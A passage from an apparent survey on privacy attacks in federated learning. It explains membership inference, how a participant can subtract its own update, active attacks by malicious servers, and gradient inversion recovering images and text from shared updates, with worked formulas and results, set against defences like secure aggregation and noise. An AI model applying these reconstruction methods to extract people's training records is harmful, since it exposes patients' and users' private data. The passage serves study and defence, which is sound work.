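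*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a small group, one participant may also act as the server. That participant sees everyone else's updates. An outsider gets at most the final weights, and only if the owners release them instead of just offering the model as an online service.

### Subtracting one's own update

A participant knows what it contributed to the average, so it can take that contribution out. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, set out the calculation. Suppose c participants each compute one gradient, and the server takes a plain average, G, and makes one step with learning rate η. A participant who has the global weights from before and after the round can calculate

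G = (old W − new W) / η.

Multiplying G by c gives the sum of everyone's gradients. Subtracting the participant's own gradient, g, leaves the sum of the others', and dividing by c − 1 gives their average:

R = (cG − g) / (c − 1).

With two participants this becomes R = 2G − g, which is exactly the other participant's gradient.

Suppose two hospitals jointly train the drug-reaction model, starting from the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0). Each has one record. Hospital B's is the patient with measurements (2, 1) who reacted badly, and hospital A's is a patient with measurements (1, 3) who did not. Hospital A's gradient is (0.269, 0.807, 0.269), and it can calculate from the change in the global weights that the average gradient is (−0.243, 0.215, −0.054). It doubles this average and subtracts its own gradient to get hospital B's gradient, (−0.755, −0.377, −0.377). Dividing the first two entries by the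 third again gives the measurements of hospital B's patient.

The formula depends on a plain average, a known c and a single gradient step per round. If the server weights participants by their number of records, the attacker needs to know its own share of the records, s, and the formula becomes R = (G − sg) / (1 − s). Hospitals running a joint project would probably know these numbers, but a phone owner probably wouldn't. Removing one phone's contribution from an average over hundreds also changes little. If participants add random noise to their updates, R also contains that noise.

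If participants take several local steps, the attacker can still apply the same subtraction to their final local weights. With two participants, this gives the other's local weights exactly. But the attacker can't treat the difference between those weights and the starting weights as a single gradient. After two local steps, for example, the difference combines a gradient at the starting weights with another at intermediate weights that the other participant never sent.

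Zhao and colleagues count taking several local steps as a privacy benefit, because it hides the intermediate steps. It should mostly hinder attacks that rebuild records from a gradient, and it may not hinder even those. Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering other participants' sentences from R equally well across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. Several local steps may not protect against membership inference, because an attacker who recovers another participant's local weights has white-box access to a model that has just been trained on that participant's data alone.

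### Watching the model train

Nasr and colleagues measured how well insiders can infer membership. In their main experiments, four participants trained together and sent their weights to the server after each pass through their data. The passive attacker used the same kind of attack network as in attacks on finished models, but the network received measurements from several points in training at once, so it could also learn from how those measurements changed.

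A series of snapshots of the model should help an attacker because a small gradient on a record in one snapshot could mean either that the record was in the training set or that it is easy for the model. Nasr and colleagues tracked gradients during training on Purchase-100 and found that they shrank over time for members of the training set but not for non-members.

The server's attack was much more accurate with snapshots from later in training. Against AlexNet, it was right 57.4% of the time with five snapshots from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85.1% of the time with five snapshots spread between passes 100 and 300. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the model first learning features common to all the data, and only later starting to fit unusual records.

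The table gives their results for passive and active attacks on DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-100. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Attacker | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Watches the global weights | 72.2% |
| Participant | Also raises the loss on chosen records | 76.7% |
| Server | Watches each participant's weights | 79.2% |
| Server | Also raises the loss on chosen records | 82.1% |
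| Server | Isolates the target from the other participants | 84.3% |
| Server | Isolates the target and raises the loss | 87.3% |

The passive participant did slightly worse than Nasr and colleagues' attack on a single finished DenseNet, which was 74.3% accurate. The passive server exceeded that accuracy on DenseNet, but did slightly worse than the equivalent attacks on finished models for Purchase-100 (72.4% against 73.4%) and Texas-100, a set of hospital discharge records (66.4% against 68.3%). The lower accuracies seem to be due to averaging, which dilutes each participant's influence on the global weights.

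These comparisons are confounded because the finished models had trained on different amounts of data. The AlexNet experiment varied when the attacker took its five snapshots, not how many it took, so it doesn't show the effect of taking more either. Nasr and colleagues call repeated updates a key factor in the attacks' accuracy, which is plausible, but none of these results measures how much each extra snapshot adds.

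Dilution has a clearer effect. A passive participant's attack on AlexNet was 89.0% accurate with two participants in total, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The main results give 73.1% for four in what looks like the same experiment, so differences of a few points mean little. This attacker used the averaged weights unmodified. With two participants, it could have subtracted its own weights from the average and attacked the other participant's directly. It would also have known whose record it had found, whereas in a larger group a positive result only shows that some participant trained on the record.

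The attackers in these experiments knew a lot about the training data. For CIFAR-100, they trained their attack network on 15,000 known members, half of a participant's dataset. Each participant had 30,000 images from a collection of 60,000, so an attacker who was also a participant shared some training images with its victims.

*United We Defend* (2026) describes two later attacks that don't need a list of known members. FedMIA compares the target participant's updates with those of the other participants, which it uses to estimate how a model behaves on a record it has not trained on. The attacker therefore gets something like LiRA's "out" models for every round without training any shadow models. FTA also needs no training. It measures how steeply the model's confidence and loss on a record change from round to round.

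### Pushing the model and watching it recover

The active attack by Nasr and colleagues makes use of the fact that training corrects large errors. The attacker picks a record x and moves the weights in the direction that makes the model worse on it:

new W = old W + γ × (gradient of the loss on x)

γ sets the size of the change. An attacking participant sends the altered weights to the server, which averages them in as usual. If x is in another participant's training set, that participant's next round of training starts with an unusually high loss on x and quickly reduces it. If no participant is training on x, nothing specifically reverses the change, and the gradient on x keeps growing as the attacker repeats it.

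In the drug example, a push on hospital B's patient with γ = 0.1 raises the loss on that patient from 0.47 to 0.57. Hospital B trains on the patient's record, so its next step corrects the error and is larger than it would have been without the push. Training at a hospital without that record does not specifically correct the error.

The gains from this were modest. Nasr and colleagues tested the active attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, roughly the size of the improvement in any one experiment. But increasing the loss improved accuracy against all four targets, by about 3 points for the server and by 3.2 to 4.5 points for a participant, so the effect is probably real.

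A malicious server can also isolate its target by withholding the other participants' contributions, so the target keeps training on its own data from its own earlier weights. Averaging no longer dilutes the target's model, so it stores more about the target's records. On DenseNet, isolation alone improved the attack more than raising the loss did.

### Detecting the attacks

The server can't detect a passive participant, because it sends exactly the messages the protocol calls for. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that active participants send unusual updates but can keep them within the range that a server's safety checks tolerate. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes one such attack, AGREvader, which blends the malicious gradient with a normal one so that the combined update stays close to those of honest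 participants.

If the server is the attacker, the participants have to detect the attack themselves. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* (Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, EuroS&P 2025) presents both an attack by the server and a way for participants to detect it. The server already knows most of a person's record and tries to infer one missing yes-or-no attribute.

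The server chooses one neuron, a small unit in one of the network's layers, and replaces the weights leading into it with values that make it respond strongly only to the target record. It then sends the altered model out for training. These weights barely change unless a participant trains on the target record, because other records produce almost no gradient for them. The server has also arranged for the sign of the target record's gradient to depend on the missing attribute, and it can read that sign from the average update without seeing any participant's individual update.

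Gomes and colleagues tested the attack on models that rated celebrity photographs as attractive or not. The models showed no sign of overfitting, with 79% accuracy on both training and new photographs. For training-set members, the attack's AUC, measured only over false positive rates up to 25%, was around 0.8 or more on all six attributes tested and over 0.9 on the best. The attack did no better than guessing for non-members, and this difference indicates leakage. It was much weaker on a dataset of Android users' permission choices, where the AUC passed 0.7 for only a few attributes.

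Their defence compares each neuron's weights with those from the previous round. If the distribution has changed too much, the participant restores the old weights and continues training. This caught nearly all the attacks and made them no more accurate than guessing. A simpler check, which looks for a sudden drop in the model's accuracy on local data, alerted at least about 85% of participants to the main attack. The weight comparison would probably work less well in practice, because Gomes and colleagues used the threshold that worked best in their tests, which a real participant would have to guess. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes similar checks against servers that alter the model to rebuild training records.

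The weight comparison works only because participants receive readable weights every round. Withholding the weights to stop curious participants would also stop honest ones from checking on the server.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Brännvall, Linge and Östman describe the usual method in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total.

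Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 7 for a particular weight. A and B agree on a mask of 10, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6. The server receives:

- from A: 5 + 10 + 4 = 19
- from B: 3 − 10 + 6 = −1
- from C: 7 − 4 − 6 = −3

The total is 15, the same as 5 + 3 + 7, but none of the three messages reveals a hospital's update. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random. Participants also give one another pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks, so the server can still compute the sum if someone drops out.

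Secure aggregation takes away the server's main advantage over the participants. Nasr and colleagues' passive server was 79.2% accurate because it saw each participant's weights separately. With secure aggregation it would see only the global weights, as a participant does, but unlike a participant it would have no update of its own to subtract. They didn't test this case, but the passive participant's 72.2% is a reasonable guide to how accurate the server could be.

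Everyone can still see the average and the global weights. The masks have to cancel for the server to have a usable model to send out, and participants need readable weights to carry out the next round of ordinary training. Secure aggregation therefore protects participants from the server but not from each other. In a group of two, each participant can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

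Secure aggregation also leaves some active attacks open. Gomes and colleagues designed their attack to work under it, since the altered neuron leaves its trace in the average. And secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs that a participant is misbehaving.

### When participants don't get the weights

Federated learning gives participants white-box access only if they receive a readable copy of the shared model. Most systems do this, but not all.

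*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a form of federated learning in which participants never exchange weights. Each participant trains its own model privately, runs it on a public set of unlabelled data and shares only the predictions. The server combines these and sends them back, and each participant trains its model to match them. The participants' models can have different architectures. A participant learns less about the others' models than an ordinary black-box attacker would, because it sees only combined answers to a fixed list of inputs.

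Chang and colleagues report that sharing predictions significantly reduces the risk of membership inference. When participants also trained their models to resist such attacks, the attacks' accuracy fell to near that of random guessing, and the models lost little of their usefulness. However, the system needs a suitable public dataset, which may be hard to find for subjects such as rare diseases.

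Sharing only adapters is a less convincing exception. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that participants train on top of a large model whose own weights stay fixed. Participants and the server exchange much less data, but each participant normally needs both the large model and the current adapter on its own computer to train. It then has all the weights and can calculate any gradient. This would not apply if the server ran the large model itself and kept its weights private.

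Participants can still see the global weights even when their updates are encrypted. Brännvall and colleagues used homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In their design, participants encrypt their updates and add the encrypted updates together, and only the combined update becomes readable. Each participant still ends up with the global weights.

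A system could in principle keep the global weights encrypted throughout, but participants would then have to train on encrypted numbers. Every operation adds noise to an encrypted number, and too many operations make the result meaningless unless the system periodically removes some of the noise, which is slow. Training a network takes far more operations than adding updates together. A more practical option might be to decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware that the participant can't read.

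In vertical federated learning, participants hold different information about the same people. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a bank with financial records and a hospital with medical ones. Each participant typically trains only the part of the model that handles its own data, so it has white-box access only to that part.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, asked whether they could legally train a model with federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. The country's privacy regulator, IMY, took on the project as its first "regulatory sandbox", in which it advises on how the law applies to a new technology. To qualify, the project could not have started processing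 the personal data in question, according to IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

The plan was ordinary federated learning. Each provider would train a model on its own patients' data and send what the project called its "lessons" to a central server. The server would combine them into a global model and send that back for another round. According to IMY's slides *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), the lessons are the model's weights, and the project used no real personal data.

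In its *English Summary*, the regulator IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training a model on its own patients' data. IMY considered that if the providers shared what their models had learned, either could use membership inference or model inversion to obtain personal data from the other, although doing so would be "cumbersome". It concluded that combining the results of local training into a common model would disclose personal data between the providers, but warned against assuming the same for every form of federated learning.

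IMY said the law might allow that disclosure if the information was not secret, but patient data in Swedish healthcare generally is. IMY did not assess whether any exception to the secrecy rules applied, so the providers had no clear legal basis for the disclosure, which federated learning requires.

IMY based its conclusion on what these attacks could do in principle, since the project had no real patients' data that could leak. Brännvall and colleagues question how well published attacks would work on well-trained models, because many of the successes involved overfitted ones. Nasr and colleagues' 89.0% for two participants, for example, came from badly overfitted AlexNet models, and a model that predicts readmissions from hospital records might reveal much less. But having only two providers is the worst case for privacy, because each could recover the other's weights by subtracting its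 own from the average.

Brännvall and colleagues, who worked at AI Sweden and the research institute RISE, looked for a technical solution to the problems IMY had identified. In their experiments, homomorphic encryption kept the models useful. The results for differential privacy were inconclusive, and its strictest form could make the models considerably worse. The researchers favour encryption, which would hide each provider's update from the server and from anyone intercepting the messages. However, in a group of two, either provider could subtract its own update from the decrypted total to get the other's.

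## Reconstructing training data from shared updates

An attacker who has isolated another participant's update still has to reconstruct the records from it. This step, called gradient inversion, almost always requires the model's weights as well as the update. An update is a list of changes to the weights, and different data can produce the same list if the starting weights differ. Most attacks therefore guess the data, use the weights to compute the update that the guess would have produced, and compare it with the real one. The server and the participants can do this because they ordinarily hold the weights in every round, but someone who intercepts an update without having the weights can't.

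The exception is a linear layer, whose input an attacker can sometimes find by simple division.

### The exact case: one linear layer

A neuron in a linear layer computes w·x + b from its inputs x, weights w and bias b. Let e be the neuron's error, the rate at which the loss changes as that sum increases. The gradient is then e × x for the weights and e for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x, without using w or b.

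If a record x = (3, 5) has an error of 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, 5), which is the record. The same division recovered the record of hospital B's patient earlier.

If the update also covers a second record, (1, 1), with an error of 0.3, that record adds a weight gradient of (0.3, 0.3) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The participant sends only the totals, (0.9, 1.3) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight total by the bias total gives (1.8, 2.6), a blend of 40% of the first record and 60% of the second, in proportion to their errors. Countless other pairs of records would give the same blend, so an attacker can't recover the two records from these three numbers alone.

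A real layer has many neurons, which may blend the records differently. Most deep networks also apply an activation function to each neuron's sum, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A record that gives a neuron a negative sum adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if a neuron responds to only one record in the batch, an attacker can recover that record exactly from the neuron's gradient.

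A dishonest server can arrange this. Suppose it gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 1), so that the two records produce sums of 8 and 2 before the bias. A neuron with a bias of −5 responds only to (3, 5), and one with a bias of 0 responds to both. If the errors are the same at both neurons, subtracting the first neuron's gradient from the second's leaves (0.3, 0.3) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight values by the bias value gives the other record, (1, 1).

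The server doesn't know in advance which biases will separate the records, so it has to try many over several rounds. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More Guessing* that an earlier attack of this kind gave no way to determine whether it had isolated one record or several. A blend of two rows in a hospital's table can look like a plausible patient, whereas a blend of two photographs usually looks wrong. Their attack adds an algebraic test that certifies when a single record has been isolated, and it recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data. The attack works only if participants accept the altered weights without checking them and send a single gradient computed on all their data.

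### Guessing the data and comparing gradients

When the server leaves the model alone, division usually returns blends, or the network has no suitable layer to divide. Zhu and colleagues' attack from 2019 instead searches for data that would explain the whole gradient:

minimise over x and y: ‖∇L(x, y; W) − g*‖²

Here g* is the gradient the participant sent, x and y are the attacker's guesses at the record and its label, and ∇L(x, y; W) is the gradient the guess produces on the current weights. The search starts with random data and adjusts it to bring its gradient closer to g*, keeping the weights fixed, unlike in training.

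Geiping and colleagues changed the objective in 2020, and Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use their version as the basis for newer tests:

minimise over x: 1 − (∇L(x, y; W) · g*) / (‖∇L(x, y; W)‖ × ‖g*‖) + λ × TV(x)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. In the linear example, halving the error on (3, 5) would halve the gradient but leave its direction and the record unchanged. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much it counts. This term favours smooth pictures over random speckle. The label y is no longer an unknown, because an attacker can usually work it out first if no two records in the batch share a class.

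### Images and modern networks

Valadi and colleagues tested whether a server that follows the protocol could rebuild photographs from the updates of networks that people would use in practice. They made the task easy for the attacker by using a single picture, a single gradient step and a known label in most tests, and by choosing pictures that were especially easy to rebuild. They also tuned each attack and repeated it from different random starts, 30 times per model in the main test.

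They first strengthened the attack itself. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using the mean and variance of the current batch. These layers also keep running averages, which participants send back with their updates. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows both averages, so it can calculate

batch value = 10 × new average − 9 × old average.

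If an average moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's own value was 5.0. A correct guess at the pictures has to reproduce such values throughout the network, which rules out many wrong guesses. On one small network, using these values nearly doubled the similarity between rebuilt and original pictures, from 0.030 to 0.054 on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Both scores are very low, and Valadi and colleagues judged success partly by looking at the pictures.

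| Model | Data behind the update | What the attack rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | 16 small pictures | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | 16 small pictures | Nothing recognisable |
| Swin-T | 1 photograph | Rough shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 photographs | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | 1 photograph | Traces of colour |
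| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 1 photograph | Almost pure noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | 1 photograph | Noise or faint colour |

Small differences in design strongly affected vulnerability. The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same size and depth, and differ mainly in the order of their operations. The version that resisted became vulnerable when participants computed their updates with fixed averages in the normalisation layers, which is not how people normally train it. YOLOv8-nano also became vulnerable under this condition, but only slightly. Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked small pictures accurately after the researchers adapted their first layers to low resolution. Results from such adapted networks therefore provide little evidence about the standard versions.

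A failed search may mean that the gradient lacks the information needed to reconstruct the picture, or only that the search moved in the wrong direction. To distinguish these, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true picture. At each step, they checked whether any of ten random steps of the same length would have reduced the gradient mismatch more. For the three object detectors in normal training, at least one of the random steps did 88% to 97% of the time. The mismatch would therefore have given a search starting from noise almost no guidance towards the picture.

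Two of the classifiers that resisted the attack, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, had different results on the same test. With small pictures, a random step did better than a step in the true direction only 1% of the time for ConvNeXt-T and 9% for ViT-B/16, but the attack still failed. Starting it from a partly corrupted copy of the true picture didn't help much, because the result was only about as good as the starting point. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many different pictures produce nearly the same gradient in these networks.

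That explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. Other attacks have done better on vision transformers such as ViT-B/16. GradViT, published in 2022, rebuilt photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from their gradients. It favoured guesses whose internal statistics matched those of a separate network trained on photographs. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this result but exclude such learned priors from their conclusions, since a server may have little information about what participants' data looks like. A prior can also add convincing detail that didn't come from the gradient, so a sharp picture is weak evidence of leakage unless it matches the original in ways the prior couldn't have supplied.

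A second attack, APRIL, recovers a transformer's input without searching for it. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports that the recovery is exact when the batch contains one example and the attacker can see the gradient of the position embeddings, which encode where each part of the input belongs. APRIL may not work on every model that Valadi and colleagues tested, but it shows that a gradient can contain a record even when gradient matching fails to find it.

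The evidence therefore suggests that a server that follows the protocol and has no learned prior is unlikely to rebuild photographs by gradient matching from a standard modern network, even when an update comes from a single picture. However, each setting used only one target picture, and the researchers chose the main one because it was easy to rebuild from Swin-T, which may have made the other models look safer. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, much like the setups they found vulnerable. Their results don't cover text or tables, so they don't show how great the risk would have been in the Swedish hospital pilot, which would have used tabular records.

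### Why text is easier to recover exactly

An attacker reconstructing text can test every token in the model's vocabulary and accept or reject it, because the vocabulary is a finite list, whereas photographs have no such list. Text can still seem harder than images to recover by gradient matching, because a search can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness, and one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence.

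Sometimes an attacker can read the list of tokens directly from the shared update. A language model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers, called an embedding, per token. If training changes this table and the model uses a separate one for its output, only the rows for tokens in the data have a non-zero gradient, so the attacker can identify the tokens by checking which rows changed. Many projects freeze the embeddings during fine-tuning, which removes this leak.

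DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't need it. It uses the first attention layer, which multiplies the embeddings by a table of weights. If Z holds the embeddings of all the tokens in the batch, one per row, and E holds the errors at the layer's output, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ × E.

Every column of this gradient is a combination of the batch's embeddings, just as (1.8, 2.6) was a combination of two records. DAGER tests each token in the vocabulary to see whether its embedding could be one of those combined, rather than trying to separate the embeddings.

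Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, and the batch contains "high" = (0, 1, 1) and "fever" = (1, 0, 2). In every blend of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The attacker can find this rule from the gradient's columns, which all obey it. "High" and "fever" fit the rule, but "cough" = (1, 1, 0) doesn't, so it wasn't in the batch. In a real model, the attacker measures how far each candidate's embedding lies from the span of the gradient's columns (the set of all their possible blends) and counts a distance of almost zero as a match.

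If the batch also contained "cough", blends of the three embeddings could produce any three numbers, so every word in the vocabulary would pass the test. The same happens in a real model when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the hidden dimension, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Below that limit, DAGER can identify the tokens and then use later layers to put them in order.

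Meerza and colleagues' tests show that this limit can be sharp. They used DAGER to attack GPT-2, whose hidden dimension is 768, as it trained on film reviews. The recovered text scored 75.3 out of 100 for overlap with the original words when there were 32 reviews (roughly 670 words), but zero when there were 64 (roughly 1,340 words).

### Recovering sentences one by one

A participant attacking the others is usually above this limit, because the average it sees combines everyone's tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues found a way to work with such averages by recovering some sentences first and then removing them. The attacker starts with the average of the others' gradients, having subtracted its own, and repeats four steps:

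1. It lists the tokens that appear in the data, using the rows of the embedding table that changed.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, keeping the few most promising beginnings at each stage.
3. It checks which candidates were really in the training data.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from the average and starts again with what is left.

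The second step works because the output layer also has one row of weights per token. The gradient for the "fever" row contains the hidden state, the model's internal summary of the text so far, from just before each "fever" in the data. If the attacker has correctly guessed "the patient has a high", running the model on those words gives the same hidden state that the other participant's copy produced. A close match with the "fever" row suggests that "fever" comes next. The attack combines this clue from the gradient with the model's own estimate of how natural the sentence sounds, and it recovered nothing without the clue.

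In the third step, the attacker computes the gradient that the whole candidate sentence would produce. If the sentence was in the data, it should appear in the average at the same strength for each of its tokens. The attack accepts a candidate only if at least three different tokens give nearly the same strength and one of them is near the end. Requiring a token near the end stops the attack from accepting the beginning of a longer sentence.

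The fourth step resembles the subtraction that separated (1, 1) from the blend. In the main test, four participants each contributed 32 film-review extracts of up to 16 tokens, so the total number of tokens was about 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 extracts exactly, and seven more passes, each starting from a cleaner average, recovered another 49. The attack accepted no incorrect sentences in any of the eight passes.

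Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. In an appendix test at 2.7 times the hidden dimension, they recovered a higher share, 123 of 128 e-mail extracts. The attack recovered names, telephone numbers and a street address from Enron e-mails. Success falls towards zero in larger averages, and longer texts cause mistakes. When the researchers allowed texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.

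DAGER and two other attacks recovered no complete sentences in the same tests, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence, because the model never uses that token to predict another one. An otherwise perfect sentence therefore counted as a failure. On measures that count partial matches, the new attack still did better in almost all settings.

The attack exceeds DAGER's limit partly because it uses a language model's first feed-forward layer, which is typically about four times as wide as the hidden dimension. The calculation also depends on the number of different tokens rather than the total, so a word that appears 50 times counts once, although its many contexts then become harder to separate.

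The full attack needs a particular training setup:

- Participants train all the model's weights, including separate input and output embedding tables.
- The model has a parallel design, in which the attention and feed-forward layers of each block read the same input side by side. Pythia and GPT-J do, but many popular models run the two in sequence.
- The server applies a plain or size-weighted average of the updates. When it used an adaptive method called FedAdam, the attack recovered nothing, though a version designed for FedAdam might.
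- Nobody adds noise to the gradients.

A reduced version works on sequential models, but much less well. Across the tests on GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exactly right. On Mistral-7B, a larger sequential model, it recovered 7 of 32 short extracts. The strongest results so far apply to a small family of models, but there is no obvious reason why subtracting confirmed sentences should be limited to them.

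### Shared adapters

Participants who fine-tune a large language model together usually share only adapters, and some researchers expected this to protect the participants' data. A smaller update contains less information, but how well it protects the data depends on the adapter's design and on whether the server follows the protocol.

The most widely used type of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a larger, frozen one. The width of the thin tables' narrow side is called the rank, and is typically between 1 and 64. The gradient therefore has few columns, and combinations of them can cover only a small part of the space that the batch's tokens occupy. DAGER works only when the number of tokens is no larger than the rank, so a 16-token sentence is too long for an adapter of rank 4.

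FedSpy-LLM, an attack by Meerza and colleagues, only partly gets around this limit. In their setting, the attacker is a server that follows the protocol and sees each participant's update separately. The attack matches gradients as Zhu and colleagues did, but also penalises guesses whose embeddings lie outside the gradient's span. For adapters, it adds another penalty to restrain the parts of each embedding that the gradient doesn't determine. To order the recovered tokens, it tries each in the next position and keeps the token whose gradient best matches the real gradient.

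The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the attack recovered pairs of neighbouring words from batches of four short sentences. SLoRA is a version of LoRA for federated learning, and FedAdapter inserts small layers into the model.

| Model | All weights trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-2 | 91.2 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 93.1 | 36.3 | 30.0 |

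Adapters cut recovery by more than half, but what remained could still be enough to reveal a name or a diagnosis.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a server that also follows the protocol. The attack targets adapters that begin with a linear layer and a ReLU. One adapter sits directly after the embedding table, so dividing the weight gradient of each neuron in its first layer by the bias gradient gives a blend of token embeddings, as in the linear example. The attack checks which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings in the span of these blends. It then assembles sentences from those tokens, discards ungrammatical or incoherent ones, and tests the rest against the next adapter's gradient. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with batches of 128 sentences, it recovered essentially all the text on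 three datasets.

Those adapters were unusually revealing because they were half as wide as the model's hidden dimension, whereas a LoRA table of rank 4 is a tiny fraction of it. Chen and colleagues show that the attack can distinguish at most as many tokens as the adapter has neurons, and in their tests narrower adapters leaked less. This limit probably explains why the attack recovered everything from GPT2-Large with 32 film reviews and nothing with 64. The researchers attribute the failure to GPT-2 reading text in only one direction, but Qwen2.5 does the same and the attack didn't fail on it. They also ran only the first two layers of each model, because their computer couldn't hold the rest. The attack mainly uses gradients from those layers, but errors propagated back through a full model could behave differently.

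A dishonest server can extract text even from very narrow adapters. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) altered both the frozen model and the LoRA weights before sending them to participants. The altered model labels each position with its own pair of very large numbers and passes the tokens through its layers almost unchanged. Each column of a LoRA table then receives a gradient dominated by the token in one chosen position. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token sentence. The attack recovered single sentences almost perfectly from most of the models tested. With 64 sentences in a batch, it recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

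The altered model is useless for its intended task. Sami and colleagues argue that this may not matter to the attacker, since one round is enough and participants rarely watch the training closely. However, if the frozen model is supposed to be a public one, a participant could detect the attack by comparing the model with the published weights before training. This check would not detect FedSpy-LLM or Chen and colleagues' attack, which do not alter the model.

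### Larger batches, more local steps and noise

Larger batches make every attack described here harder, because more records contribute to the same gradient. Swin-T stopped leaking once a batch held two photographs, but attacks can often recover text from much larger batches. On clinical notes used to train GPT-2, FedSpy-LLM's score for neighbouring words fell from 70.4 with 16 sequences to 7.6 with 128. Shrikanth and colleagues found little difference between adding sentences through larger batches and through more participants. When the average covered 512 short sentences, their attack recovered 43% in one case and 41% in the other.

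Extra local steps are less reliable as a defence. Suppose a participant trains twice on the record (3, 5), with errors of 0.2 and then 0.15. The weight gradients add up to (1.05, 1.75) and the bias gradients to 0.35, so dividing the first sum by the second still gives (3, 5). Repeated steps on the same data change the errors but not the inputs to the first layer, so the combined update stays within the span of those inputs. Steps on new data do help, because they mix more records into the update.

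This may explain why Shrikanth and colleagues' attack worked equally well with different numbers of local steps. But their published derivation covers only a single gradient per round, so the result needs to be confirmed in other setups. The hidden intermediate steps should hinder gradient matching more, but Valadi and colleagues cite a 2022 attack that recovered data after several local passes.

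Adding noise is the most effective defence in these studies, but they include little information about how much it harms the model. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered 78% of the sentences without noise and none at any noise level they tried. Shrinking large gradients without adding noise had no effect on the attack. Shrikanth and colleagues didn't report how the noise affected the model.

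Meerza and colleagues kept the noise very low because more of it substantially reduced the model's accuracy. In a test on BERT with four film reviews per batch, noise alone didn't lower FedSpy-LLM's score for neighbouring words, which was 63.6 without noise and 68.1 with it. Combining the noise with a limit on the gradient's size lowered the score to 47.2, but a defence this weak would still expose a good deal of text.

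Chen and colleagues tried a much wider range of noise strengths. A strength of 0.01 left their attack almost perfect, and a strength of 2 cut its success to below 2%. They conclude that enough noise to stop the attack makes the model unusable, but their evidence for this is weak. BERT's accuracy was 81.2% at a strength of 0.0001 and 69.2% at 10, five times the strength needed to stop the attack, and they give no accuracy figures in between. In their tests, the server added the noise, so it couldn't protect participants from the server itself. For that, participants would have to add noise before sending their updates.

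As an alternative, they tested sending only the largest entries of the gradient. The attack's success rate was still around 65% when 90% of the entries were dropped, and fell to about 25% when 99% were dropped.

How much noise reduces performance also depends on the model. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict heart attacks and heart failure from the records of about 660,000 people in Sweden, divided between four counties. Each county added noise to its own updates, which reduced the performance of logistic regression more than that of a small neural network.

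These models had only 11 and 66 weights. The smallest county had more than 68,000 patients with ten measurements each, and an update of 11 numbers is far too short to determine all those measurements. An attacker therefore could not reconstruct the whole dataset from one such update, unless a participant trained on very few patients at a time. The noise would mainly protect against narrower attacks, such as membership inference.

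## Substitute models that copy the decision boundary

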